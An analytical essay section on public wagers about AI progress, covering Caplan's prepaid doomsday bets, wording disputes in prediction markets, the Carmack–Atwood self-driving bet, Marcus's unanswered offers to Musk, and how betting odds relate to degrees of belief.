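Growth bets cover only part of what people fear or hope for from AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects no dramatic change. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically in either direction by the end of 2044, though Karnofsky could not collect if the change were human extinction.

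Prepayment solves this problem. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger amount if the world survives. Caplan first did this with Yudkowsky, sending him $100. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). In the exam bet, Caplan received the advance payment instead.

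Nobody else bet with Caplan on these terms until Greg Colbourn did in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan would therefore win even if AI had killed most people or taken power from all of them.

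If $250 becomes $500 in *t* years, the annual return is

2^(1/*t*) − 1.

With three and a half years to run, this is about 22% a year after inflation, and it would be 19% over a full four years. The 2017 bet takes 13 years to double Caplan's money, or only 5.5% a year.

The two bets are therefore very different evidence of what the pessimist believes. US stocks have returned nearly 7% a year after inflation over the long run. At 7%, the $100 would have grown to $241 by 2030, enough for Yudkowsky to repay Caplan and keep $41, so even someone who thought extinction was impossible could have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet.

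Colbourn can't expect an ordinary investment to double in under four years. If he values a dollar equally now and in 2030, he breaks even when $250 = (1 − *p*) × $500, where *p* is the chance that AI ends the world by then. He must therefore put that chance at 50% or more to expect not to lose money. The bet is only $250, though, and he may value the publicity. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, an earlier and much larger bet, he apparently wrote that betting against someone who wasn't worried about AI would send a stronger signal, and Caplan isn't worried about it.

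Caplan also argues that pessimists don't take their own view seriously. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they meant what they said. A reader agreed and couldn't understand why pessimists weren't betting Caplan much more.

The argument has some force. A bank, like Caplan, can't collect after the end of the world, so someone who expects the world to end should find borrowing unusually cheap. But then pessimists who can borrow at ordinary rates have no financial reason to bet with Caplan. At 10% interest, a $250 loan would grow to about $349 in three and a half years, much less than the $500 plus inflation that Colbourn will owe.

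But many people can't borrow much on good terms. One participant in the discussion of the earlier bet said they could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise above 15%. Such loans normally require collateral worth more than the loan, so the borrower could sell the cryptocurrency and spend the proceeds instead. Lenders who don't ask for collateral look at income and limit how much they lend.

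The larger weakness in Caplan's argument is that most pessimists aren't certain of extinction. Suppose someone can borrow at 10% above inflation for three and a half years. If they value a dollar equally now and later, borrowing pays only if they think the chance of extinction in that time is above 28%. Even someone who puts it at 50% has, by their own estimate, a 50% chance of having to repay everything.

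How much they should borrow depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. Under that assumption, the person who expects extinction with 50% probability should spend about 43% more now than they plan to spend in 2030 if they survive. That would be a big change in how they live, but they would still borrow far less than they could.

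Caplan also assumes that pessimists want the money for their own enjoyment. Many would rather spend it on preventing the catastrophe, which is an even better reason to want it early. But if they succeed, they have to repay the loan, and a campaigner who has gone bankrupt by then will find it harder to deal with the next danger.

Their savings would be a fairer test than their debts, because people can stop paying into a pension without a lender's approval. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction by 2030 has much less reason to save for old age. If such people save as much as their neighbors, that supports Caplan's argument.

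Caplan is also the only bettor anyone could see win, because Yudkowsky and Colbourn win only if humanity goes extinct. If people are alive in January 2030, that will be weak evidence for his view. Suppose a reader is evenly split between Caplan's view that extinction by 2030 has almost no chance and a moderate pessimist's view that the chance is 30%. If humanity survives, the reader's confidence in Caplan's view should rise from 50% to about 59%.

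## Which wordings held up, and which led to disputes?

A bet on whether any humans will be alive in January 2030 can be settled without a judge. Most bets on AI leave more room for argument, and careful drafting helps only up to a point. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, reviews four well-known disputes over small print and concludes that three arose from genuinely ambiguous rules. Bettors can't foresee every case, so they need to choose who or what will decide the ones they missed.

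### Who or what decides

Wordings that name an official statistic give the most certainty. The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specify the exact table and series, so Moll and MacAskill will read the same number. The main risk is that the number is later revised. In March 2025 the prediction market Kalshi took bets on how many people had watched the Oscars, and promised to settle them when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* printed a preliminary figure within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first figure, so traders who had correctly bet on a larger audience lost.

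Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a guide to rulings on the rival market Polymarket, makes whoever proposes a result largely responsible for knowing whether the source's data are preliminary or final, because the market's rules do not always make this clear. The growth bet avoids most of this problem by waiting for the third estimate in close cases and ignoring revisions published after it settles.

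The source used to settle a bet can also be wrong. A Polymarket bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and the market paid out on it. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. GDP figures are much harder to tamper with than a map like this, but an AI company's report of its own test score deserves more caution.

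A bet on an official statistic is less closely tied to what the two sides disagree about. GDP, for example, leaves out much of what free software is worth to its users, so AI could improve people's lives a great deal without changing GDP much.

An existing exam is closer to what most arguments about AI are about, and it comes with human results for comparison. Nobody wrote Caplan's midterms or the mathematical olympiad to favor one side of a bet. But an exam tests only a sample of what a person can do. A student who gets an A in labor economics can probably also explain a pay dispute to a colleague. The same grade is weaker evidence that an AI can do so, because its abilities are more uneven.

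Benchmarks are cheaper to run than exams, and a computer can usually do the marking. The score is precise, but bettors may not know what it means until they read the questions, as Barnett found with MATH. Developers also stop testing models on old benchmarks, so a bet can depend on a score that a new model could easily reach but that nobody has measured.

Letting one of the bettors decide can bring the result very close to the original dispute, because the bettors know best what they disagreed about. But that bettor has a conflict of interest, and even an honest one can be too generous to his own side, as Alexander was when he claimed victory early in the image bet. Victor Taelin, a programmer, went further and made his own ability the standard in an offer that Taylor quotes. He was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm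 that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. He called this objective, but nobody else could easily measure his ability. Taylor marked the forecast false.

An agreed panel, such as the one Marcus and Brundage plan, has no such conflict and can consider the plain sense of a claim, but bettors can't predict how strict the judges will be. More judges don't necessarily make rulings more predictable. Polymarket leaves its rulings to owners of a cryptocurrency, who stake it on their votes and lose it if their side loses. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. When he appeared in something close to one, the voters switched sides several times before settling on no.

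The committee for the Turing test bet has even more power than a panel, because Kurzweil left it to the committee to write the detailed procedures. The committee can adapt the test to technology that nobody imagined in 2002. But it may write the procedures after the weaknesses of language models are widely known, so its choices could favor one side.

### Gaps that recur

The same few omissions come up in bets on very different milestones.

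| Gap | One bet's answer | Another bet's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must one system do everything? | Marcus–Brundage: the tasks may not go to ten completely separate systems | Barnett–Besiroglu: a different system may reach each milestone |
| How much human help? | Carmack–Atwood: none during the journey | Litt–Besiroglu: anything short of detailed mathematical guidance |
| What may it cost? | Litt–Besiroglu: $100,000 of computing per paper | Marcus–Brundage: about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task |
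| Performed or only feasible? | Carmack–Atwood: passengers must be able to pay for the cars | Marcus–Brundage: feasible is enough |
| Could the AI have seen the test? | Marcus–Brundage: films and novels must be new | Barnett–Besiroglu: only the olympiad questions must be outside the training data |
| Who pays for the test? | Kapor–Kurzweil: usually whoever calls the session | Marcus–Brundage: no rule |

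Letting different systems reach different milestones is reasonable if the bet is about progress in the field as a whole, but less so if the winner will claim that AI has become general. It can be hard to say what counts as one system, since a single commercial product may send different requests to different models with different tools. A workable rule would be to require the same product with the same settings for every task.

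Describing the human help allowed with words like "little" invites disputes because people disagree about how much a hint helps. It is safer to list what people may do, as Christiano did before the 2025 olympiad when he allowed them to translate problems into a formal language.

Without a cost limit, a company could win a bet about ordinary ability by spending a fortune on a single success. A fixed limit becomes easier to meet as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a given result halves every year, an AI that needs $1 million per paper today will meet Litt's $100,000 limit in about three years and four months. The limit therefore affects when AI reaches the milestone more than whether it does.

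A bet that requires somebody to perform the feat favors the side predicting slower progress, which can win because nobody tried or a regulator refused permission. A bet that only requires the feat to be feasible favors the side predicting faster progress, and judges have to guess whether the feat was possible. One compromise is to count a feat that someone performs within six months after the deadline, if the system used existed before the deadline.

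Another problem with requiring a product to be on sale is that a useless one might qualify. In an online discussion, someone considered betting against a prediction that humanoid robot maids would be available by 2026. They lost interest when they realized that a flashy but useless robot might count if it brought its maker $300,000.

**Leaked tests.** An AI can score well on questions it saw in training without being able to answer similar new ones. The Barnett–Besiroglu terms, which Manifold reproduces, guarded against this for the olympiad but not for MATH or APPS, even though their questions were public. Using new questions solves the problem, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

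If a bet's terms require an AI to perform a task but nobody has to pay for the test, the side betting on slower progress can win simply because the test was never run. Bettors could avoid this by setting aside part of the stakes for the test, though small stakes would not cover much.

### Level 5 cars

The technical term "Level 5" may decide the bet on self-driving cars that John Carmack and Jeff Atwood made in 2022. Carmack, a programmer, co-created the video game Doom, and Atwood co-founded Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if completely autonomous cars that meet Level 5 of the SAE J3016 standard are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. The loser pays $10,000, possibly adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

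The standard comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and has levels from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving and never needs a passenger to take over, but only within stated limits, such as certain streets or good weather. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, and in any conditions, that a competent person could manage in an ordinary car.

The difference between Levels 4 and 5 is where and when the car can drive itself, not how well it drives. A car that has never had an accident is still Level 4 if it has to stay inside one city. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the car to do, so Carmack and Atwood can't rely on an official test result to settle their bet.

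Robotaxis have spread considerably since 2022. By spring 2026, Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, offered public rides in 11 US markets, according to Sherwood News, including Phoenix and Los Angeles, two of the country's ten largest cities. Tesla's service operated in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with a smaller presence in Dallas, and still used safety monitors. In July, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* described Tesla as apparently half-pausing the program until the next major version of its driving software. Waymo's cars drive only within defined service areas, so they are Level 4 at most, and no company seems to offer the public a Level 5 car.

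Suppose that by December 2029 Phoenix has 20,000 robotaxis and no human taxi drivers. The cars go down every street in the city and crash far less often than human drivers do, but a passenger can't take one to a cabin in the mountains two hours away because it is outside the service area. That limit makes the cars Level 4, so Carmack loses, even though most people who saw the city would think he had been right about self-driving cars.

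Polymarket's traders had a similar experience in January 2026, when US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. The market on a US invasion resolved as no because its rules required an offensive intended to establish control over territory, although many people would call what happened an invasion.

Carmack could argue that a service limited to one city qualifies, because the terms combine a standard without geographic limits with a list of cities. Atwood explains Level 5 as the car performing all driving tasks under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. In replies to readers, he added that one of the ten most populous cities would be enough, in any form that people can pay for. If the car only has to handle all conditions within that city, a service covering every street in Phoenix might qualify, even though the same cars could fail in Chicago if they stopped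 for snow that human drivers can handle. Carmack would then benefit from choosing the city with the easiest weather.

Readers of the announcement disagreed in this way. One would have taken Carmack's side because Waymo already let anyone book a driverless car in Tempe, next to Phoenix. Others replied that a service with geographic limits is Level 4 by definition. Those who replied have the better case, because the bet's terms name the standard that defines the levels. However, Atwood's post doesn't name a judge.

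Remote staff are another possible source of dispute. When a robotaxi gets stuck, a person in a control room can give it advice, and the standard allows this as long as that person doesn't drive the car. Atwood told a reader that remote human intervention is still human intervention. On that reading, a car could meet Level 5 of the standard and still not win Carmack the bet.

Atwood said he bet because everyone underestimates how hard fully autonomous driving is. If he wins only because of a service boundary, the result will be weak evidence for that claim. A better measure for both men might have been the share of all taxi trips in a large city that driverless cars complete without human help.

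Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. In *Longbets series*, Barnett (2020) asked whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024. The answer was clearly no, and 126 forecasters had put the chance at 1%. In September 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox opened a service there to the public. Forecasters gave 85% to a new version of the question, listed on the same page, with a May 2029 deadline. Zoox's first rides were free, so some of the remaining doubt may have been about the meaning of "commercially".

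### Marcus, Young and the robotaxi race

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, but Polymarket's rules counted the launch only if the service was open to all Austin residents. On June 30, Fortune (2025) reported that only people with invitations could ride, many of them Tesla fans with large online followings. One account had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, or roughly $50,000 in all, and stood to lose all of it at the deadline, even if its owner had correctly predicted that Tesla would start a robotaxi service that month.

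A Manifold question about whether Tesla would become a competitor to Waymo that summer set a looser condition, requiring ten ordinary members of the public to use the service by the end of August. The organizers later decided that Tesla had met this condition. They had ruled that rides with a backup driver in the driver's seat would not count, but Tesla put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat. Nobody had anticipated this, so traders argued about whether the cars were really Level 4.

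Around the same time, Marcus bet the forecaster Nathan Young on the progress of Waymo and Tesla robotaxis. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) closes on December 31, 2026, and should resolve by March 1, 2027. The stakes and exact terms seem to have received little public attention. Marcus has long criticized Tesla's claims, so he presumably took Waymo's side. Eight early forecasters gave him a 66% chance of winning and Young 27%. By the autumn of 2025, with 58 people forecasting, the figures were 90% and 8%.

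"Progress" could refer to cities, cars, rides or miles without a human driver. These measures could disagree in a close race, but so far the race has not been close. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 190 million miles without a human driver. Unless the terms contain something unusual, Marcus is likely to win on any reasonable measure, so the wording will hardly matter.

Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* is more precise. A ride counts as fully autonomous if nobody in the car operates the controls or watches the road ready to intervene. It must also cover a meaningful distance and not follow a fixed track. The question includes rides in privately owned Teslas, which may explain why the market's probability was as high as 13% in May 2026. If Tesla had released software that let millions of owners stop watching the road, it could have overtaken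 Waymo within weeks. The definition doesn't exclude remote monitoring, which could still cause a dispute.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, avoided most of these problems when it asked how many US metropolitan areas Waymo would serve at the end of 2025. It used official metropolitan areas and stated that rides through another company's app, such as Uber's, would count. On November 22 it ruled that San Jose was separate from San Francisco because the official list has them as two areas. The distinction might seem odd to riders, but forecasters had more than five weeks to adjust.

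### Rewriting one claim as two bets

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor rated this mostly false but found it hard to assess because AI's abilities are so uneven. Marcus (2022) had drafted a $100,000 bet on an earlier claim by Musk about AI. Suppose Ana now believes AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of next year, Ben doubts it, and they want to bet $500 each.

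Question writers often use a clairvoyance test, in which they ask whether someone who knew every fact about the future, but not what the bettors had in mind, could name the winner. Ana's claim fails this test, mainly because it has two meanings. Suppose an AI scores 70 out of 100 in each of ten subjects, and ten specialists each score 95 in their own subject and 40 in the other nine. Each specialist averages only 45.5, so the AI is smarter overall than any one of them, but in every subject one of the specialists beats it by 25 points.

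They could start with a narrow bet. Ana wins if, by the end of next year, one AI model outscores every human contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The developer must finish the model before the contest. The model gets the students' time limits, one attempt and no human help, and the official graders mark its answers. If the graders decline, Ana and Ben will split the cost of paying three former medalists to do it.

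Ana could win this bet with a program that only solves olympiad problems. Few people would call that program smarter than any human, just as few would say that about a chess program that beats the world champion. She could also lose with a brilliant AI, because if one student gets all 42 points, an AI with a perfect score can only tie. Changing "more" to "at least as many" would fix that, but after an easy exam Ana might then win because the AI had tied with several teenagers.

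A broad bet would come closer to the claim:

- Ana and Ben choose 20 occupations by lot from an official list, leaving out physical work.
- In each occupation, an experienced specialist and the AI do the same one-day piece of work, which someone has written after the model's release.
- Three experts compare the results without knowing which is which, and decide by majority.
- Ana wins if the experts prefer the AI's work in at least 15 occupations.
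- The same AI product does all 20 tasks with the same settings, no human help and at most $1,000 of computing per task.
- Ana and Ben split the cost of the test, and if it has not taken place by the end of the following March, the bet is off.

This too could give the wrong answer. The AI might win 18 of the one-day contests but be unable to keep a project going for a month or learn from its mistakes, in which case most employers would still prefer the specialist. It could also be better than all 20 specialists but lose by chance. If the experts would prefer its work 70% of the time in every occupation, it has only a 42% chance of winning at least 15. No human could pass this test, so Ben could win even if the AI was smarter overall than any one person. If they instead compared the AI with a single person across all 20 occupations, Ana's bet would be much easier to win, because nobody is an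 expert in that many fields.

More clauses would remove some of these problems. *Mantic Monday* discusses having language models write the rules, since they can list pages of unusual cases, although they may also make things up. But Ana would still have to decide which meaning of "smarter" to bet on.

They could reduce the role of chance by using five pieces of work in each occupation and giving the occupation to whoever wins at least three. The same AI's chance of winning the bet would rise from 42% to about 91%. But at $600 for a specialist's day and $200 for each expert's review, paying the people involved would cost $120,000 instead of $24,000. For a $500 bet, Ana and Ben would probably choose the olympiad.

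## Why are many offers refused, and what do odds say about belief?

Ana and Ben both want to bet, but many public challenges about AI end when one person proposes a bet and the other declines or never replies. The best-known offers of this kind are those Gary Marcus made to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI. There seems to be no public record of Musk answering any of them.

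### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The next day, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if, in 2029, AI could do at least three of five tasks. Four of them, on films, novels, code and proofs, reappeared with small changes in Marcus's bet with Brundage. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen.

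Technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000 within hours. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Bets site beside Kapor and Kurzweil's bet.

Marcus made the second offer in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million that Musk was wrong. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus's account, reports that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered moments later to make it $10 million.

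On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reports that Musk was talking to the head of the software company Vercel about AI agents that can hack. Marcus again made Musk a $1 million offer. On September 2, Marcus wrote that Musk had not responded to either $1 million offer, though Marcus had allowed only two days for an answer to the latest one.

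Marcus described the new forecast as the old one with the date moved from 2025 to 2027. Musk had also said at Davos in January that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026). The three claims differ somewhat, because "anything digital" leaves out physical work and the other two may not. Still, the changing dates are a better reason to doubt his next forecast than the unanswered offers are.

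### What his silence shows

Wadhwa and Marcus said Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, or else admit that his pronouncements were hunches. The Next Web (2022) called him "the world's richest blusterer". But Musk could have believed his forecast and still ignored the offer.

Musk's silence would be strong evidence of insincerity only if he would probably have replied had he been sincere. Suppose there was a 90% chance that he would ignore such an offer if he believed his forecast, and a 95% chance if he didn't. An observer who started out 50% sure that he was insincere should then become only 51% sure. Three silences would raise this to 54% if they were independent, but they probably aren't, since a habit of ignoring challenges would explain all three. On the same assumptions, acceptance would have been much stronger evidence, making the observer 67% sure that he was sincere.

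The 90% figure is plausible. A $500,000 stake is the same share of a $200 billion fortune as 25 cents is of $100,000, so Musk had almost no financial reason to accept or refuse. A win would have drawn little attention, but a loss would have been news around the world. Accepting would also have encouraged other people to challenge him.

In *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken the 2024 bet in Musk's place either. He added that one of his readers had set up a prediction market, where 93%, including Marcus, expected Musk not to take it. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no reply, so at least his staff probably knew about it.

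An offer that hardly anyone expects to be accepted is also weak evidence of what the person making it believes. Someone who thought Musk had a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose $200,000 on average by betting $1 million against him at even odds. With only a 7% chance that he would accept, the expected cost of making the offer would be $14,000, and some people would pay that for the publicity. Marcus has explained at length why he expects slower progress, and those explanations are better evidence of his beliefs than his offers.

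The terms gave Musk further reasons to hesitate. One reader of Marcus's 2022 letter complained that practically nobody could cook well in a random kitchen or write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Anyone who agreed with this reader could expect human-level AI by 2029 and still expect to lose the bet. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. He thought this was obvious, and it is a sensible reading of "general". But if Musk had already accepted the bet, this would have been an important change to its terms.

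The 2024 offer was harder to assess because it had no list of agreed tasks. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would beat Musk. If AI had independent 99% chances of mastering each of 100 kinds of work, it would have only a 37% chance of mastering them all. Marcus's examples of things AI would probably not do by the deadline also included babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest. Musk may have meant something weaker, and if so, he could refuse this bet and still believe what he had said.

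### How agreed odds limit belief

When two people agree on odds, each should think the bet is at least fair, so the break-even probability can lie anywhere between their estimates. Suppose Ana gives AI an 80% chance of passing some test and Ben gives it 30%. At even odds and $1,000 a side, Ana expects to gain $600 and Ben $400. If Ben holds out until Ana stakes $3,000 against his $1,000, she still expects to gain $200, while he expects to gain $1,800.

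The final odds depend on what the bettors believe, but also on who is more eager and who makes the first offer. People often settle on even odds because they are simple. For example, Litt's even odds on the Riemann hypothesis are consistent with him thinking a proof was almost impossible.

The limits hold only if money is all the bettors care about. If the attention Ana gets from a $1,000 bet is worth $200 to her whether she wins or loses, she can accept even odds while thinking she has only a 40% chance of winning. DeBoer was open about such a motive, subtitling his offer to Alexander with the complaint that a wager is the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously. A loss is also easier to accept if the stake goes to a charity the loser likes. This is one reason to take seriously Marcus and Brundage's note that their odds do not reveal Marcus's beliefs.

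Small stakes make the odds even less informative. At $100 a side, someone who takes even odds with only a 30% chance of winning loses $40 on average, about the price of an evening out, and might accept for fun. Someone with a 60% chance gains $20 on average but might refuse because that is hardly worth an hour of arguing about terms.

Large stakes cause a different problem. Under the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money, a person with $20,000 in savings should not bet $10,000 of it at even odds without at least a 63% chance of winning.

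### Seven years of interest

The 2022 offer had about seven years to run. Over that time, $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to $1,407, so the date of payment can matter as much as the odds. Suppose Ana and Ben each bet $1,000 on whether AI will pass a test in seven years, and both could earn 5% a year elsewhere.

| How they pay | Ana's lowest acceptable chance that AI passes | Ben's lowest acceptable chance that AI fails |
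|---|---|---|
| The loser pays $1,000 at the end | 50% | 50% |
| Ana gives Ben $1,000 now, and he pays her $2,000 if she wins | 70% | 30% |
| Both put $1,000 now into an account without interest | 70% | 70% |

If the loser pays at the end, interest shrinks the present value of a win and a loss equally, so the break-even probability stays at 50%. If Ana pays first, she gives up $1,407 for a chance at $2,000, so she needs a 70% chance of winning to break even (1,407/2,000). Ben can invest her money, so he can accept the bet even if he thinks she has almost a 70% chance of winning. The stakes still look like even odds to people who don't know when each side paid.

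If both bettors pay at the start, anyone who puts AI's chance between 30% and 70% should refuse both sides. Someone can have a clear opinion, say 65%, and still have no reason to bet. Gwern found much the same problem with Long Bets, where Kelly wanted to host the 2022 bet.

### Payment and judges

A bettor must also consider whether the loser will pay, as Levy learned from Kozdrowicki. If Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben won't pay when he loses, her $1,000 win is worth only $800 on average. To break even at nominally even odds, she needs a 56% chance of winning. Prepayment, as in Caplan's bets, protects only the person who receives the money.

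Distrust of the judge can have a larger effect. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2029, but thinks a strict judge would recognize it only three times in four, expects to win 45% of the time and should refuse even odds. Opponents may distrust the same judge for opposite reasons. A reader of Marcus's 2024 offer trusted Marcus to recognize real AGI, but asked how anyone would get Musk to admit that something was *not* AGI. The reader expected that by the end of 2025 "halfway reasonable people" would be arguing that AGI had arrived, and wanted an objective benchmark.

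The Riemann proof led to a dispute of this kind. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* quotes Musk's post of November 22, 2026, which called the arrival of superintelligence "unequivocal". On the same day, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, denied that the proof meant AGI had arrived, because a brilliant mathematician had to guide the work. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that there were still no Level 5 self-driving cars, although most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports their exchange and notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence. If Musk and Marcus had bet on the arrival of either one without naming a judge, both might now claim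 to have won.

### What the winnings would buy

In the growth bet, the winnings might be worth less to Albanie because the world would be richer. In other bets they might be worth more. If a dollar is worth *v* times as much in the world where a bettor wins as in the world where they lose, someone who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even at

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *vb*).

A translator who expects powerful AI to take away her work could bet on its arrival as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, she could accept even odds with only a 33% chance of winning. Someone to whom a dollar would be worth half as much would need a 67% chance. If both thought the chance was 50%, the translator would take the bet and the other person would refuse it.

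It is unclear which case applies to Musk. The hedge fund Situational Awareness told its investors that superintelligence would wipe out most of the value of most companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. am730's *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷* (2026) describes the letter and Musk's mocking reply, in which he agreed that superintelligence and robots would far exceed all human activity but stressed the timing of investments. If the fund is right, Musk would be much poorer in a world where he won a bet on superintelligence, so the winnings would be worth more to him, though $10 million would still make very little difference to someone with his fortune.

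### Betting and degrees of belief

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed the old method of measuring a belief by the worst odds at which a person will bet on it. He thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot, some people enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may itself change what someone thinks. Musk, for example, might reasonably have become less confident on learning that several experts would stake $500,000 against him.

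Ramsey's solution was to measure how much a person values each outcome before measuring belief. He began with a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she doesn't mind whether the better of two prizes comes with heads or with tails, she gives heads a probability of one half. Choices between gambles on such a proposition then provide a scale of value. If she is indifferent between a certain outcome worth *A* on that scale and a gamble worth *B* if some claim is true and *C* if it is false, her degree of belief in the claim is

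(*A* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*).

With *A* = 40, *B* = 100 and *C* = 0, the probability is 40%. The values have to include everything the person cares about in each case. This is easy to arrange for a coin toss but very hard for AGI, which might make her rich, unemployed or dead. The dollars at stake in a bet are only part of *B* and *C*.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar account, best known from a 1937 essay. In a simple version, Ana must name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if AI passes a test, and an opponent then decides whether she buys or sells at that price. Suppose she thinks the chance is 30%, which makes the ticket worth 30 cents to her. If she names 50 cents, the opponent can make her overpay, and if she names 10 cents, he can make her sell for too little, so her safest price is 30 cents.

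The prices must also be consistent with each other. If Ana names 60 cents for a ticket on AI passing and 50 cents for one on AI failing, the opponent sells her both for $1.10 and pays back $1 whether the AI passes or fails. De Finetti showed that people can avoid guaranteed losses of this kind only if their prices follow the rules of probability. Prices that follow those rules may still be badly wrong.

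De Finetti's method requires Ana to name a price and trade at it on whichever side her opponent picks. Public bets have no such rule, so Musk didn't have to name a price and could refuse to take either side.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that a degree of belief is not the same thing as a willingness to bet, however carefully someone describes the bet. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has no preferences. He may be confident that a certain mountain lies across the valley, but he has no reason to bet on it. If such a monk is possible, people can have beliefs without corresponding betting odds. On this view, bets can still be evidence of belief, but refusing a bet doesn't show that the belief is missing.

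### Is it insincere to refuse?

People usually refuse a bet for ordinary reasons. They may object to gambling on moral grounds, dislike the terms, distrust the judge or not want to give a critic more attention. Alexander, for example, wanted a longer period than deBoer offered. Calling everyone who refuses insincere would favor people who enjoy betting and have money to spare, neither of which makes a forecast more accurate.

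In November 2026 Musk himself mocked Marques Brownlee, a YouTuber who reviews technology, over a bet. Brownlee had promised to shave his head on camera if Tesla's Cybercab became publicly available for under $30,000 by the end of the year. Tesla began taking orders from selected customers at $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month, but had not delivered any cars. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Elon Musk call MKBHD a chicken?* (2026) reports that Musk insulted Brownlee after a Tesla supporter complained that he hadn't conceded. The insult was unfair, because the deadline hadn't passed and Brownlee could reasonably question whether sales by invitation counted. But if Musk thinks Brownlee should stand by a public promise, he has little reason to object when people ask him to stand by his own forecasts.

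When someone tells a large audience that a guess is likely or certain, he affects what they invest in, study and fear, so it seems fair to expect him to say what would prove him wrong. Musk's forecast of August 2026 had about 1.5 million views within days, and Marcus complains that journalists usually report such claims without checking the earlier ones.

One answer is that Musk has already risked far more than $10 million on xAI, which Mint calls his most direct bet on the future of AI. That shows he expects AI to be valuable, but it doesn't test his predicted dates. xAI could make a fortune from software that is merely useful, and a bold forecast might help it raise money even if the forecast proved false.

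Musk could test his forecast without betting. He could publish a probability for the end of 2027, list the digital tasks he has in mind and name someone outside his companies to judge them. If he disliked Marcus's terms, he could propose his own. As long as he does neither, people have good reason to give his next date little weight, but they can't tell whether he believes it.

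## What do the settled bets reveal about each side's calibration?

Ten public bets on AI milestones have ended so far. The side that expected slower progress won four of the five bets made before 2020, and the side that expected faster progress won all five made from 2022 onward.

### The tally

The break-even probabilities in the table are the faster side's.

| Bet | Made | Deadline | Break-even probability | Winner | When the milestone came |
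|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v. McCarthy and others, chess match | 1968 | 1978 | 50% | Slower | 11 years late |
| Levy v. the CHAOS programmers, rook endgame | 1974 | 1975 | Probably 50% | Slower | Perhaps 3 years late |
| Levy v. Arlazarov, rook endgame | 1977 | About 1978 | About 50% | Faster | In time |
| Levy's second chess bet | About 1979 | 1984 | Unknown | Slower | 5 years late |
| Tromp v. Cook, Go | 1997 | End of 2010 | 50% | Slower | 1 year late |
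| Alexander v. Vitor, images | 2022 | June 2025 | 50% | Faster | Up to 6 months early |
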